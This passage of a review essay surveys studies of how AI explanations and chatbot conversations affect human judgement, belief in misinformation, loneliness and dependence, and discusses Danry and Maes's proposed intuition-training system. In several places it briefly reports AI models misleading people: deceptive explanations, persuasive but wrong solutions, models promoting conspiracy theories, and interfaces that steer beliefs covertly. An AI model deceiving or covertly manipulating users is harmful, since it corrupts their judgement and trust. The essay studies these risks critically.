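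Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates solutions by the model DeepSeek R1 to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the solutions were wrong. Participants who saw only the solution accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the solution accepted about 75% and 58%. Those who saw arguments both for and against it accepted 68% and 47%, so this version best helped people reject mistakes.

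Palod and colleagues describe ordinary explanations as persuasive but not informative. Their own figures support a slightly more favourable view, since acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. But with 25 people in each condition, a difference of five percentage points is only about five judgements.

Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with the help of an AI's predictions. When they also saw explanations written by a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct predictions, compared with 62.5% when they saw the predictions alone. They also recovered from 47.5% of the wrong predictions, compared with 27.5% without explanations. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

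Danry's result probably differs because an LSAT question contains what a reader needs to check the reasoning. Someone who reads that Planned Parenthood has announced a bus tour can't tell from the explanation whether it is true. Sources may help with this. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants had the evidence documents while they checked facts. Explanations didn't increase overreliance, and participants often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

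## What happens to people who use chatbots for weeks, and what does Danry propose?

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session, so they can show that an AI system changed someone's judgement, but not whether that person judges better two weeks later. Danry has co-authored two studies that followed people for about a month. In one, people discussed news items with a chatbot, and the researchers checked whether they got better at spotting fakes on their own. In the other, people talked to ChatGPT every day, and the researchers measured their loneliness and their dependence on it. He and Maes have also proposed a different kind of system that would train people's intuitions.

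### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The news study builds on work by Thomas Costello, the psychologist who gave the first keynote at Danry's 2025 workshop. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo turned each description into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model for three rounds. For discussions of the theory, they instructed the model to argue against it by answering the participant's own evidence.

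People who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the group that talked about something else, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment ten days and two months later, the beliefs had not significantly recovered.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They posted corrected files that September as *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan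 told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding therefore looks secure, even if some of the original figures need small changes.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversations at a time. The effect survived when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade people without facts or arguments. Similarly, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models became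 much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to give only accurate information.

These results suggest that people changed their minds mainly because the AI gave them evidence they didn't have. Someone who has heard the evidence against one conspiracy theory knows more about that theory, but may be no better at judging the next claim.

### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

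Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested whether such conversations teach people to detect misinformation themselves. They recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks.

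Each news item paired a headline with an image. Some items were real, and AI models had generated the others, including a report of violent clashes in San Francisco over California's ban on same-sex marriage. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged the item again. The chatbot searched the web for the headline, examined the image and argued for the correct answer over up to nine exchanges. Finally, participants judged four new items alone.

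The researchers had tried the chatbot on 55 items and dropped the six it got wrong, so it was supposed to be right every time. Participants who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who began with a right answer kept it in 99%.

| Measure | What participants judged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Four items, alone, at the start of a session | 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, not significant |
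| With AI | The same four items, after discussing them | 21.3 points higher than before the discussion, on average |
| After AI | Four new items, alone, at the end of a session | 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 |

The gain with the AI compares people's judgements of the same item before and after a chatbot argued for the right answer. It shows that the chatbot persuaded people, but they could have improved this way without learning anything they could use elsewhere. Accuracy before AI use is the best test of lasting skill, because in weeks 2 and 4 participants hadn't used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy after AI use is harder to interpret, because it could rise if people applied what they had just learned, or fall if they had got used to the chatbot doing the checking or were tired at the end of a 40-minute session.

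The 15.3-point decline is measured from the end of the first session to the end of the last, not from before to after talking to the AI. Nearly all of it came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at telling real from fake. If they had only become more willing to call everything real, they should have got more of the real items right. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had come to trust the AI to verify things became less vigilant.

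The experiment can't establish this, because it had no group that did the same task for a month without AI. Such a group might also have become bored or careless by the third session. The researchers acknowledge the gap and say that this comparison should come next.

It is also unclear whether accuracy changed differently before and after AI use. The 95% confidence interval for the change before AI use runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the true fall could have been as large as the one after AI use, or there could have been none. The interval also makes a sizeable improvement unlikely, which supports the title's claim that the conversations built no lasting skill. The abstract's warning that AI may "degrade" people's long-term abilities has weaker support.

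Each person judged only two fake items at the end of each session, so one mistake changed their score on fakes by 50 percentage points. Rani and colleagues report 1,512 ratings for each of the three measures, but 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions would produce only 804, and the degrees of freedom in their regression imply about 660. They also spread their 49 items over the sessions, so accuracy could have fallen because the later fakes happened to be harder, even if nobody's ability had changed.

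Participants' own accounts varied. The researchers classed 27% as starting out sceptical and coming to feel that the AI was teaching them, although accuracy in the sample as a whole did not improve. Another 21% seemed to grow more passive. One of them said that the AI had compared sources "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". But the paper also uses this person's answers to illustrate a group that became more critical of the AI, so the groups are not clearly separate.

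The researchers also looked for kinds of conversation that were associated with better judgement. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, not statistically significant) and better on new fakes afterwards (0.29). This fits Danry's earlier result for AI-framed questioning. But the correlations appear to be based on only 48 cases, and with 21 strategies to compare, a few will look promising by chance. Guiding questions also correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before AI use. Earlier conversations may have helped, or people who were already good at spotting fakes may have prompted the chatbot to ask more guiding questions.

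### Loneliness and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied social and emotional effects rather than reasoning in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team, which included Danry, came from the Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They talked about whatever they liked, an assigned personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or an assigned impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence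 on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

The chatbot version people were randomly assigned clearly affected how long they talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The effects on well-being were much smaller. At equal daily use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people with text (by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less dependent (by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5). People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who conversed freely (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06).

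In these comparisons, the researchers adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, but that time depended partly on which version they had received. Six minutes is about average for the engaging voice, but someone who talks to a text chatbot for that long is an unusually keen text user. Comparing people who spent the same time with each version therefore brings back some of the differences between people that random assignment should remove.

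The most worrying results are correlations with daily use, which participants largely chose for themselves. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues accounted for each person's starting scores, but they can't tell whether the chatbot harmed people or whether people having a bad month turned to it more.

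Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the month. As in the news study, there was no group without a chatbot, so the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported the same trial alongside data from ordinary users. Danry and others at MIT were contributing authors. The OpenAI researchers ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and received 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

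The two datasets also show that it matters whether people choose voice or text themselves. In a preliminary sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose, text conversations were more emotional. The two papers counted the signs somewhat differently, and the trial used modified voices. Still, the obvious explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, and that voice itself has less effect than the ordinary conversations suggest.

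Among people who used the chatbot a lot, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Fang and colleagues wonder whether these users were coming to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving and losing confidence in their own abilities, which would bear on Danry's main subject. They didn't measure this reliance or loss of confidence, and leave the idea for future research.

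### Training intuition instead of prompting reflection

In their 2026 workshop paper *Augmenting Intuition*, Danry and Maes argue that tools for better reasoning have focused too much on reflection. Reflection takes effort and is rare, so people will still make most judgements by intuition, and a tool that only prompts reflection does not change their intuition.

But intuition can improve. Radiologists learn to notice abnormalities in a scan within milliseconds, and experienced firefighters recognise a type of situation and act without comparing options. Danry and Maes cite experiments in which training in logic or common fallacies made people better at detecting flawed arguments later. They suggest that with enough practice, people could sense immediately that an argument is bad.

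They sort existing techniques into five kinds, two based on reflection and three on intuition.

| Kind of intervention | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on reflection | The AI withholds its answer until the user has given their own | Users tire of it, or come to depend on the prompts |
| Selective reflection | The system asks for a second look when a user is very confident of a wrong answer | It interrupts at the wrong moment or misses a serious error |
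| Cued intuitions | The interface hides names and photos that could trigger bias, or highlights weak evidence | The effect varies with context, and users may not know that anyone is steering them |
| Shaping intuitions | A label marks a persuasive personal attack as a fallacy | Users may reject the label, or fail to apply it elsewhere |
| Creating new intuitions | Users practise spotting illogical arguments, with feedback, many times | Practice takes time, and the skill may not carry over to other subjects |

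AI-framed questioning is a form of always-on reflection. Danry and Maes want to keep such methods, which they consider essential for new, ambiguous or high-stakes problems, but they want a system that can choose among all five.

Such a system would first need to sense the user's state. Eye movements can indicate attention, facial expressions can indicate confusion, and changes in the skin's electrical conductance can indicate arousal or mental load. The system would also draw on data such as emails, searches and document edits to build what they call a cognitive map, a long-term model of how the person reasons and where that reasoning tends to go wrong. It would use the user's current state and this map to decide when and how to step in.

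Suppose the map showed that a user often generalises from vivid stories. When that user read about the gamer who slapped another, the system might highlight that the story is about one person. If the user still seemed sure that games make people violent, the system might ask a question. After many such cases, the user might notice the weakness without help.

Danry and Maes propose this but report no prototype or experiment. Other researchers have tested many of the parts separately, but this doesn't show that they would work together. It is much harder to infer from someone's gaze and skin that they are about to accept a bad argument than to detect that they are aroused or confused.

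The system would also have to correctly identify bad arguments. The smartwatch fact-checker and the essay tool both made mistakes. A user can at least dispute a mistaken explanation, but if a system repeatedly trained someone to feel that a sound kind of argument was wrong, the error could be harder to notice and undo.

### Privacy, hidden influence and transfer

The organisers of the 2025 workshop had warned that someone could misuse a model of how a user thinks. Danry and Maes add that cognitive maps carry a risk of surveillance. They say users should have meaningful control over data collection, but don't say who would hold the map or for how long, or whether an employer could ask to see it.

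Hidden influence is a harder problem because it comes partly from the method itself. An interface that changes which details stand out can affect a judgement before the user thinks about it. Danry and Maes acknowledge that such techniques often work outside conscious awareness, and that someone could use them to steer beliefs for the designer's benefit. They call for openness about how a system influences its users, and for designs that make people more capable on their own instead of dependent on the system.

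Openness may protect users less than it seems to. A user could agree in general to let a system highlight weak evidence and still not notice when it highlights the wrong thing. In Danry's experiment, deceptive explanations misled people even though they could examine the reasons given, and a change in emphasis gives users even less to examine.

Another concern is transfer, which means using a skill outside the setting where a person learned it. Radiologists and firefighters see similar patterns recur and can often find out whether they were right. Misleading news constantly changes in subject and style, and most readers never learn which of their judgements were mistaken. Danry and Maes accept that trained intuitions may not carry over to other settings and could even make reasoning worse there. They say researchers must evaluate this carefully.

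The month-long news study partly shows how they could do so, since it tested people alone, on new items, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. Participants didn't improve, but this is only weak evidence against the proposal. They discussed only 12 items over the month, with a chatbot designed to persuade them, and training an intuition would probably take far more examples and a system designed for practice.
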